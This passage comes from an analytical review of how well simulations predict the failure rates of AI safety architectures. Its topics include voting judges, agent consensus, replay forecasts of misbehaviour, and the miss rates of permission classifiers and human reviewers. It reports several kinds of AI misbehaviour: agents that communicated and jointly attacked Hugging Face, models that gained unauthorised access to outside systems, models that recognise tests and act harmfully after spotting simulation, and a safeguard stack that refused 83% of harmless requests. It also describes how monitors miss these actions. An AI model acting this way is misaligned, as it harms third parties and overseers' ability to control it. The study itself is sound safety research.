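Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In the mathematics task, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive value of *p* for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, but a scripted user then insisted that it was 5, and the model often agreed. In the secret-key task, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5-turbo had to keep an employee access key secret from a user who tried to trick it. For each task, they collected a sample of drafts and had 50 judges vote on each one.

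| Measured beforehand | Mathematics task | Secret-key task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 62 of 100 | 11 of 50 |
| Votes approving a bad draft | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Votes approving a good draft | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Cost of one vote, relative to one draft | 0.29 | 1.41 |

They made two predictions from these data. For the first, they put the average approval rates into the formula above. For the second, they kept a separate approval rate for each sampled draft, calculated each draft's chance of passing, and added up the results. They then ran the whole system with six judges until it had released 1,000 responses in each task.

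| Share of released responses that were bad | Mathematics task | Secret-key task |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from average approval rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted from each draft's own rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured (95% interval) | 15.6% (13.4% to 17.8%) | 3.2% (2.3% to 4.5%) |

This is proper validation, since real models filled every role and their results could have contradicted the formula. But its scope is narrow. Each task used a single prompt, so the 1,000 responses are all attempts at the same request, and the samples behind the predictions came from that request too. The experiment therefore tests whether the voting formula works when the rates are right for the item, but not whether those rates would hold for another mathematics problem or another trick.

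### Checking the published arithmetic

The paper gives the threshold as *k* = 4, meaning that four of the six judges must approve. The published predictions do not follow from that value. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives these results:

| | *k* = 4 | *k* = 3 | Published prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad share, mathematics task | 3.7% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Bad share, secret-key task | 0.35% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
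| Cost, mathematics task | 8.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Drafts needed for 1,000 releases, mathematics task | about 3,180 | about 2,340 | – | 2,405 |

Both the predictions and the experiment fit a threshold of three, so the most likely explanation is that the paper misstates it. Taking *k* = 4 literally would imply that the system failed four times as often as the formula predicts in one task and nine times as often in the other.

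With *k* = 3, the formula's prediction for mathematics is off by only 0.1 percentage points. The measured rate supports the formula, but a match this close is partly luck. A sample with 62 bad drafts in 100 is compatible with a true share from about 52% to 71%, and over that range the formula predicts failure rates from 11% to about 22%.

The secret-key task shows how errors can cancel. The system produced 1,137 drafts and rejected 137, only one of them wrongly, and 32 of the 1,000 released responses were bad. So 168 drafts were bad in total, which is 14.8% of the 1,137, whereas the prediction had assumed 22%. Of those 168, the judges let 32 through. That is a miss rate of 19%, against 8% from the formula. Combining the assumed and actual values gives four possible failure rates:

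| | Judges miss 8% of bad drafts | Judges miss 19% of bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 22% of drafts are bad | 2.2% (the prediction) | 5.1% |
| 14.8% of drafts are bad | 1.4% | 3.2% (the measurement) |

The prediction overestimated how often the bot leaked the key and underestimated how often the judges missed a leak. If Watts and Sokol had corrected only the first error, the prediction would have moved further from the measurement.

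The error in the share of bad drafts is within sampling error, because 11 in 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 13% to 35%. The error in the miss rate comes from using one average approval rate for leaks that are not equally easy to spot. Suppose that judges approve four fifths of the leaks 10% of the time and the remaining fifth, which are subtler, 52% of the time. The average is still 18.4%, but the chance of getting at least three approvals out of six is 1.6% for an obvious leak and 69% for a subtle one. Overall, 15% of leaks get through, compared with the 8% predicted from the average.

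Keeping each draft's own rate largely corrects this. The 4.2% prediction implies a miss rate of about 16%, which is compatible with the measured 19%. The prediction was too high mainly because it used the same overestimate of bad drafts. With the actual share of bad drafts, 14.8%, it would have been about 2.6%.

In the mathematics task, the judges saw only the problem and the final answer, so every draft that gave way and answered 5 looked the same to them. An average rate should therefore work well, and it seems to have done so. Estimating each draft's rate from only 50 votes adds random spread, which alone would raise the prediction from 15.5% to about 17%, close to the published 17.2%. In the secret-key task, the same effect would raise the prediction only from 2.2% to about 2.5%, so most of the rise to 4.2% reflects real differences between drafts.

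### A forecast of one failure in a trillion

Watts and Sokol also use their formulas to forecast how cheaply the system could reach very low failure rates. Plotting the logarithm of the failure rate against cost for the best combinations of *n* and *k* gives nearly a straight line, so each tenfold reduction in failures adds about the same cost. Extending the line to one failure in a trillion gives these costs, as multiples of the cost of one unchecked response:

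| | Mathematics task | Secret-key task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from average approval rates | 50 | 41 |
| Forecast from each draft's own rate | 109 | 160 |

With six judges, the two methods differed by less than two percentage points in the mathematics task, too little to distinguish them in the experiment. For a target failure rate of one in a trillion, one method's cost estimate is more than twice the other's. The difference in safety is much larger. If the forecast from individual rates is right, a team that spent 50 times the baseline to reach that target would get a failure rate of about one in a million, which is a million times worse. In the secret-key task, spending 41 times the baseline would achieve only about one in a thousand.

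No experiment has tested either forecast. Measuring a one-in-a-trillion failure rate directly would take trillions of released responses, and Watts and Sokol had 1,000 per task. They chose a setting with a fairly high failure rate so that 1,000 responses would include some failures.

A larger experiment of the same kind would also leave out the most important unknown, which is the highest approval rate an unsafe response can get. The paper proves that failures fall exponentially with cost if judges approve some safe response more often than any unsafe one. As the number of judges grows and the threshold becomes stricter, the unsafe response with the highest approval rate comes to account for most of the failures. The secret-key sample contained 11 bad drafts, so the forecast depends on the one judges were most likely to approve.

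Suppose one draft in 10,000 contained a leak so subtle that judges approved it as often as a good response. A sample of 50 drafts would have a 0.5% chance of including one. If 78% of drafts were good and the judges removed every other bad draft, about one in 7,800 released responses would still contain such a leak, and adding judges could not reduce that figure.

Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that their condition holds when there are so many possible responses, and they advise experimental confirmation before any high-stakes use. Their measurements support choosing between settings that fail a few percent of the time. The trillion figure comes from the formula, so it is only as well supported as the result of a simulation with assumed error rates.

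### Committees judging items they have not seen

Predicting results for many items at once is harder because judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much this matters. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four collections with known answers: factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the models' error rates and error correlations on the odd-numbered items, predicted how committees of three to nine members would perform under every possible voting threshold, and checked the predictions on the even-numbered items.

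The performance measure was a loss, equal to the share of good items rejected plus a weight times the share of bad items accepted. The weight ranged from 0.25 to 4, to cover cases where either mistake is the more serious one.

| Assumption about the models' errors | Variation in loss explained (R²) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.840 | 0.193 |
| One shared correlation for all pairs | 0.906 | 0.148 |
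| A separate measured correlation for each pair | 0.967 | 0.088 |

Predictions based on measured error rates explained most of the variation in losses even when they assumed independence, partly because the comparison included very strict and very lenient thresholds, whose losses differ widely. Using measured correlations instead cut the typical prediction error by more than half. As in Watts and Sokol's experiment, the test items came from the same collections as the items used for estimation, so the good fit is weak evidence that the predictions would hold for a new kind of item.

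Li and Hai then used the predictions to choose thresholds. A simple majority had a loss of 60.25, compared with 52.50 for thresholds chosen by assuming independence and 50.77 for thresholds chosen with measured correlations. About four fifths of the improvement came from taking into account how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was, which was possible even under the false assumption of independence. The two methods gave different thresholds in 41% of cases, but the difference in loss was usually small. Measured correlations therefore matter less for choosing a threshold than for reporting how often the committee will fail.

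One of Li and Hai's results seems to contradict Watts and Sokol, who got a large benefit from six copies of one model. When Li and Hai asked the same model to judge the same items several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority vote of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001.

The explanation is how the errors are spread across items. A judge that misses 20% of dangerous actions might be uncertain about all of them, missing each with probability 0.2. The majority of three votes would then miss 10.4%. Or it might miss the same fifth every time, in which case three votes would still miss 20%. Watts and Sokol happened to use items on which the judges were uncertain. On most of Li and Hai's items, a given model nearly always gave the same verdict. The average miss rate can be the same in both cases, so someone planning to use repeated votes has to run the judge several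 times on each test item to find out which case applies.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking successful prediction concerns a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every move to be correct.

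They gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, independently, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the probability of completing the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead turns out to matter enormously:

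| Error rate of a single vote | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on random samples of moves. They then calculated that GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of three for a 95% chance of success. The full run had no errors.

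One successful run is weak evidence for a 95% chance of success, since a system with a 50% chance would also succeed half the time. The individual moves provide stronger evidence. The run had no errors in about a million moves, so the error rate after voting was probably below three in a million. The formula predicts about one in a billion if single votes err 0.1% of the time, so the run confirms only part of the predicted reliability. The number of undecided moves also fell exponentially with each round of voting, as the formula implies.

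The errors were not fully independent even here. Under independence, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. They were both wrong far more often when the program accepted long or badly formatted answers. Rejecting those answers, which the researchers call red-flagging, reduced these shared errors. One move still took 18 votes to settle. The model kept overlooking a small disk on top of one peg, and the votes were split between the right answer and two wrong ones.

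Several features made this task predictable. A short rule determines the correct move from any position, so the researchers could calculate every correct move in advance and measure errors on a random sample of moves from the actual task. Error rates stayed about the same as they added disks. No call received the reasoning from earlier calls, so a wrong answer could affect later calls only if it won the vote. The program could also compare answers exactly, and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

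Evidence from another puzzle casts doubt on the suggestion in Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, that millions of such agents could operate across hospitals, factories and government systems. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Even with voting, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve the puzzle reliably beyond 11 pieces a side, although the prompt again contained the correct strategy and the solution for 12 pieces a side takes only 168 moves.

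The reason was that errors clustered on a few hard moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, the rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on some, and extra votes do not help on those moves.

Suppose a model never errs on 167 of the 168 moves and errs 60% of the time on the other one. Its average error rate is 0.36%. A simulation that gave every move that error rate would predict that requiring a lead of three votes solves the puzzle more than 99.99% of the time. With all the errors on one move, the same voting rule succeeds 23% of the time.

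Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tend to get different moves wrong, which is a reason to mix models in a vote. They also improved results with one model by having it plan several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side. But because it changes what each call does, error rates for single moves no longer describe the system.

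### Agents that fail to agree

In the voting systems, a fixed program combines the models' answers. Some proposed architectures instead have the agents reach a decision among themselves, and their designers often cite the theory of fault-tolerant computing. In that theory, a Byzantine component may send arbitrary or malicious messages. A classical theorem states that if *N* components can all communicate with each other and *B* of them are Byzantine, a procedure that guarantees agreement among the honest ones exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1.

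Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of Qwen3 models on about the simplest version of this problem. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

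With no Byzantine agents, the groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were present. Adding Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest agents made agreement even rarer.

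When every agent is honest, a few lines of code would solve the problem by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a suitable procedure exists but doesn't cover agents that follow a different one. But a simulation whose agents correctly followed a suitable procedure would have predicted agreement in every run.

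In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game and then added part of the classical procedure. They used 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and varying numbers of Byzantine agents told to push the group towards high or low numbers. With 15 honest agents, the theorem allows for up to seven Byzantine ones, but the honest agents often failed to agree well below that limit. With six Byzantine agents, they agreed in none of 30 runs, and giving them 30 rounds instead of 10 did not help.

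The researchers then put a filter between the agents. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, a program removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers. In one test they set *f* to 6 regardless of how many Byzantine agents there were, since a real designer would not know the number. Each figure comes from ten runs:

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
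| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten runs could come from a true success rate as low as about 72%, but the improvement is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The filter helped even when every agent was honest. Removing the six highest and six lowest of 15 numbers leaves only two or three, so the agents had little left to disagree about.

The filter also kept working beyond the theorem's limit of seven Byzantine agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible adversary. The adversaries in these runs pushed towards the extremes, where the filter removes proposals automatically. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing numbers within the honest agents' range might get past it. On a second network, where each agent could communicate with only some of the others, the agents usually agreed without the filter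 as long as the theory's conditions held, and adding it helped little.

Some guarantees for groups of language models have been tested even less. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves that if agents learn from feedback how reliable they are and vote only when confident, the majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Karge suggests that this could reduce hallucination, meaning confident false statements by language models, and checks the theorem with a Monte Carlo simulation.

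The theorem assumes that each agent has a fixed chance of being right and that the agents' errors are independent. The simulation therefore verifies the mathematics without testing whether it applies to language models. Kohli's panel did far worse than a simulation with independent votes predicted, which is a reason to doubt that it does. Abstention based on an agent's overall record would not obviously help with shared errors, because an agent that is right on 90% of questions would still vote on the questions that every agent gets wrong.

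### What separates the successes from the failures

In the successful cases, fixed code carried out most of the architecture's procedure. Watts and Sokol's program counted the votes and discarded the drafts, and Meyerson and colleagues' program determined when an answer was far enough ahead. Each model call answered one narrow question without seeing the other answers. A formula can describe a vote-counting program exactly, so researchers only had to measure the error rates. In the agreement games, the models had to carry out the procedure themselves, and no theorem describes how they do that. Anand and Pappas improved the results by moving part of the procedure into code.

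Predictions also become less reliable when components change each other's inputs, as with the agents in the study by Sah and colleagues that revised their actions after a verifier rejected them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, although only 60% of the set was refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. Combining the individual rates as if refusals were independent would have predicted 81%. Here too, the prediction would have been close because two errors cancelled. The safeguards' refusals overlapped, which lowered the total, but assembling the stack produced new refusals that no safeguard had made alone, which raised it.

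Checkers Jumping shows that fixed code and isolated calls are not enough to make predictions from an average error rate accurate. The average worked for the mathematics task because the bad drafts looked alike to the judges, and for the Towers of Hanoi because the moves were about equally hard. It failed wherever a few items were much harder than the rest.

By these conditions, a simulation can predict only part of the running case. If a team has run the rule layer and the judge on the same representative set of dangerous actions, it can predict well how many actions in a similar set would get past both, because fixed code combines the two verdicts and neither component sees the other's. The team still has to run the assembled system to find out how the agent behaves after a block and how attentive the human reviewer is.

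A study that runs the same architecture on real models should compare more than the final failure rate. In the secret-key task, the prediction implied that releasing 1,000 responses would take about 1,250 drafts, but it took 1,137. Anyone could see that discrepancy without knowing which responses were bad, and it would have shown that one of the inputs was wrong even if the predicted failure rate had matched perfectly.

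## Comparing test results with what happens in deployment

An experiment on real models still uses items that a researcher picked. In deployment, users decide what the system has to handle, and its surroundings can differ from the test in ways nobody anticipated. The most direct way to find out how much this matters is to forecast how often a behaviour will occur, release the system, and count how often it does. OpenAI has published a large study of this kind, though it forecasts the behaviour of single models rather than of a safety architecture.

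### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used language models with fixed instructions as graders to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast for that behaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

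The 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was public by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

The same graders labelled both sets of replies, so a close match shows only that the replay predicts the graders' labels. If a grader missed half of all invented facts, it would miss half in both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would match just as closely.

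### How accurate the forecasts were

The replay was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with a conventional test made of hard prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six failures were for extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so they gave no direction. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the replay got all four right.

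Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the most common behaviour was over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, and any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the replay's predictions and 0.87 for predictions that assume nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

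The team's own test led to the same conclusion. The replay beat the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better on average. It was more useful when something had changed, winning in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the other 9. Four behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
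|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21 and had the direction of change wrong. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of 3. The replay predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. Before the release, nobody could have known which forecast to trust.

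The evidence that the replay predicts rates better than hard prompts do is also weaker than the direction results suggest. With the forecasts registered in March, an advantage as large as the observed one would have arisen by chance 13% of the time. With the April forecasts, the figure was initially 0.6%. The team then found a mistake in how it had calculated the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it raised the figure to 4.7%.

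### Errors from the traffic and errors from the test environment

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The error then splits exactly into two factors:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual).

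The first factor compares two replays of the same model in the same environment, so it measures the effect of the traffic. The second uses the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out, as errors did in the secret-key task.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replayed replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

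A team may also get the wrong miss rate for an LLM judge if its test program gives the judge a slightly different prompt, or less of the conversation, than the judge gets in production. This can happen even if every test item comes from real traffic. Rerunning the judge in the test program on saved production items and comparing its verdicts with the original ones would reveal the difference.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because a file or web page may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm under study. Williams and colleagues tried having another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding agents at OpenAI. A third model was then shown a real run and an imitated one and had to pick the real one. When the imitating model had little information, the third model picked the imitation 11.6% of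 the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could see the original record, a matching copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, among other aids. Guessing would give 50%. With these aids, the imitation looked realistic to a language model, but it may still produce the wrong error rates.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. A simulation that gives a deployed component one fixed error rate omits this variation.

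Researchers without access to private traffic can use the same method, but the results are less accurate. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Error rates measured in tests may not hold in deployment if the model behaves differently on inputs it classifies as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from a test or from ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to identify the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

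The models also noticed tests unprompted, which is harder than recognising one when asked about it. In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in production on all three of the study's measures of awareness.

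The resulting bias could go either way, since a model might behave better to pass the test or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In September 2026, Anthropic rebuilt a situation in which one of its models had done real damage, and two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. They did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% applies to the real world.

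### One model's behaviour and a stack of checks

The replay study forecasts how often one model produces a bad reply. It has no rule layer to block the reply, no judge to refer it to a person, and no second attempt after a rejection, so the results contain no information about a joint miss rate, an error correlation or how an agent reacts to being blocked. In Watts and Sokol's voting experiment, the corresponding quantity would be the share of bad drafts before any judge had voted.

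In the running case, a replay could still provide a useful input by estimating how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. Suppose it predicts 1.7 per 100,000 actions, and the rule layer and judge together miss 1.3% of them. About 0.2 dangerous actions per million would then take effect. If the true rate of dangerous proposals were 35.2 per 100,000, as with calculator hacking, the figure would be 4.6 per million, even if the estimated miss rate were exactly right.

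Replays also miss rare failures. The audit of GPT-5.4 looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. Assuming that any behaviour that appeared at least ten times would be noticed, the audit could reliably find only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear at all.

### Six miss rates for one deployed checker

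Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented example of a deployed checker. Anthropic and outside researchers have tested it on several collections of dangerous actions, with very different results:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Anthropic |
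| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a study of human reviewers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements | Anthropic |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier examined | 70% | Ji and colleagues |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's engineering account of the system. The next two come from its August 2026 announcement, by which time the company had changed the classifier. The last two come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. They attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not regard the figures as contradictory.

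A simulation designer could thus cite a source for a miss rate as low as 5.7% or as high as 81%. If a rule layer missed 13% of dangerous actions and erred independently of the classifier, the predicted joint miss rate would range from 0.7% to 10.5%. The 17% measured on real traffic may be too low, because it covers only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those that nobody noticed.

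The two rates in the last rows also differ because the classifier examined only 160 of the 253 actions that Ji and colleagues evaluated. Applying its miss rate to every dangerous action assumes that the classifier examines them all.

The false alarm rate varied even more. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal traffic but 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined in the ambiguous tasks.

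A low rate of successful attacks can be due to the agent rather than the checker. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in its reading material succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Because the agents resisted nearly every attack by themselves, the test provided almost no evidence of how many dangerous actions the checker would miss.

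Counts of blocked actions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one block. Without knowing how long the sessions were or whether the blocks were justified, nobody can tell whether the classifier is stopping harmful actions or raising false alarms.

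*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes another checker in production and reports that it wrongly blocks under 1% of requests and wrongly allows under 2%. These rates cover malicious or off-topic requests made directly by users. The paper excludes several other threats, including attacks spread over many turns and unauthorised tool actions partway through a task, so a simulation of an agent with tools could not simply use the 2% figure.

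### What approval rates reveal about reviewers

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to the August 2026 one. These high rates don't necessarily mean that users review carelessly, because we can infer little from an approval rate about how many dangerous actions people catch. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. A reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but misses 97% of the dangerous ones.

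Other user behaviour gives more reason for concern. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were willing to object when given something larger to review. But many had also arranged to see fewer permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them altogether. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the ones they are asked to approve, as Anthropic's paid testers did, catches only about 10% overall.

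Anthropic's study of those testers also allows a direct measurement of something that simulations usually assume, which is how far a person's errors coincide with a checker's. The classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

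The classifier and the testers missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about 100 misses. The error correlation φ is only 0.09, but with miss rates this far apart it could not have exceeded 0.14. Testers approved 95% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 85% of those it blocked, so they were less likely to catch a command that the classifier had missed. Adding a tester to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

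This case gives little support to Radpour's argument that people and models make different mistakes, though the main problem was that the testers caught so few dangers of any kind. Developers working on their own project would know it well, which could help them notice actions that a classifier misjudges.

Anthropic's production data show the same pattern as its experiment, but with a smaller difference. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, a ratio of 2.6. In the experiment, testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier.

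The ratios might not match even if the experiment were perfectly realistic, because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Still, a simulation using both miss rates from the experiment would predict roughly an eightfold difference for identical streams of dangerous actions, and the production figures don't support an advantage that large. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the feature, which it was about to make the default.

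A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents helps to explain why the testers missed so much (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An organisation that reviews code thoroughly may therefore review commands poorly. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely, perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and see more prompts.

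These answers are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. They show how often people say they skip a check, not the share of dangerous actions they miss. Some people who approve prompts quickly are watching the agent in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A simulation whose reviewer can only answer prompts leaves out those interruptions.

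Reviewers may get worse over months as well as within a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that relying on agents erodes the skills and awareness people need to supervise them. The paper draws on decades of automation research but gives no catch rate. If its argument is right, a break would restore a reviewer's attention but not the lost skill, and a catch rate measured when a team first adopts an agent would increasingly overstate how much reviewers catch.

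### Assumed values beside measured ones

These measurements are loosely comparable to the assumptions in earlier studies because the tasks differ. Radpour wrote about laboratory hazards, for example, and the filter in *SARC* checks purchase orders.

| Quantity | Assumed | Measured on coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught by a fresh reviewer | 100% (Turan), 80% (Radpour) | about 17% |
| Dangers caught by a tired reviewer | down to 20% (Turan), 50% (Radpour) | about 5% |
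| Dangers missed by an automatic check | 30% (Radpour), 75% (*SARC*) | 5.7% to 81% |

The assumptions about people are much too optimistic for this task. Even the fresh testers did worse than Turan assumes a completely exhausted reviewer would. This changes the practical conclusion, because giving the guard the power to block would matter far more than adjusting how often it escalates. If the reviewer catches at most 17% of dangerous actions and the guard can only run or escalate an action, at least 83% of dangerous actions take effect, whatever the threshold. Turan's best settings let through between 22% and 56%.

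The error rates assumed for automatic checks fall within the measured range, but that range is so wide that almost any rate would. A rate from the middle of the range makes a simulation realistic only if the simulated actions resemble those on which the rate was measured.

### Failures that no error rate represented

Some failures in 2026 lay outside any simulation that varies only error rates, because they broke an assumption about how the parts were connected.

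In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, although they were meant to be isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents achieved things together that none could have alone.

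A simulation of isolated agents would draw a separate random number for each one. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of joining an attack. On average, 1.2 of the 1,200 agents would join, and fewer than one run in ten million would have more than ten attackers. If the agents can communicate, suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that all of them attack together, and that otherwise none do. The average is still 1.2. A researcher who calibrated the simulation of isolated agents to this average would reproduce the average but never see a coordinated attack.

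The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September involved a different false assumption, that the test environment was cut off from the internet. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. A simulation of such a test would normally include no way for an action to affect the outside world. Adding a small failure rate to each action would not fix this, since one wrong setting exposes every run that uses the environment. Dung and Mai describe similar shared conditions, which can defeat several techniques at once.

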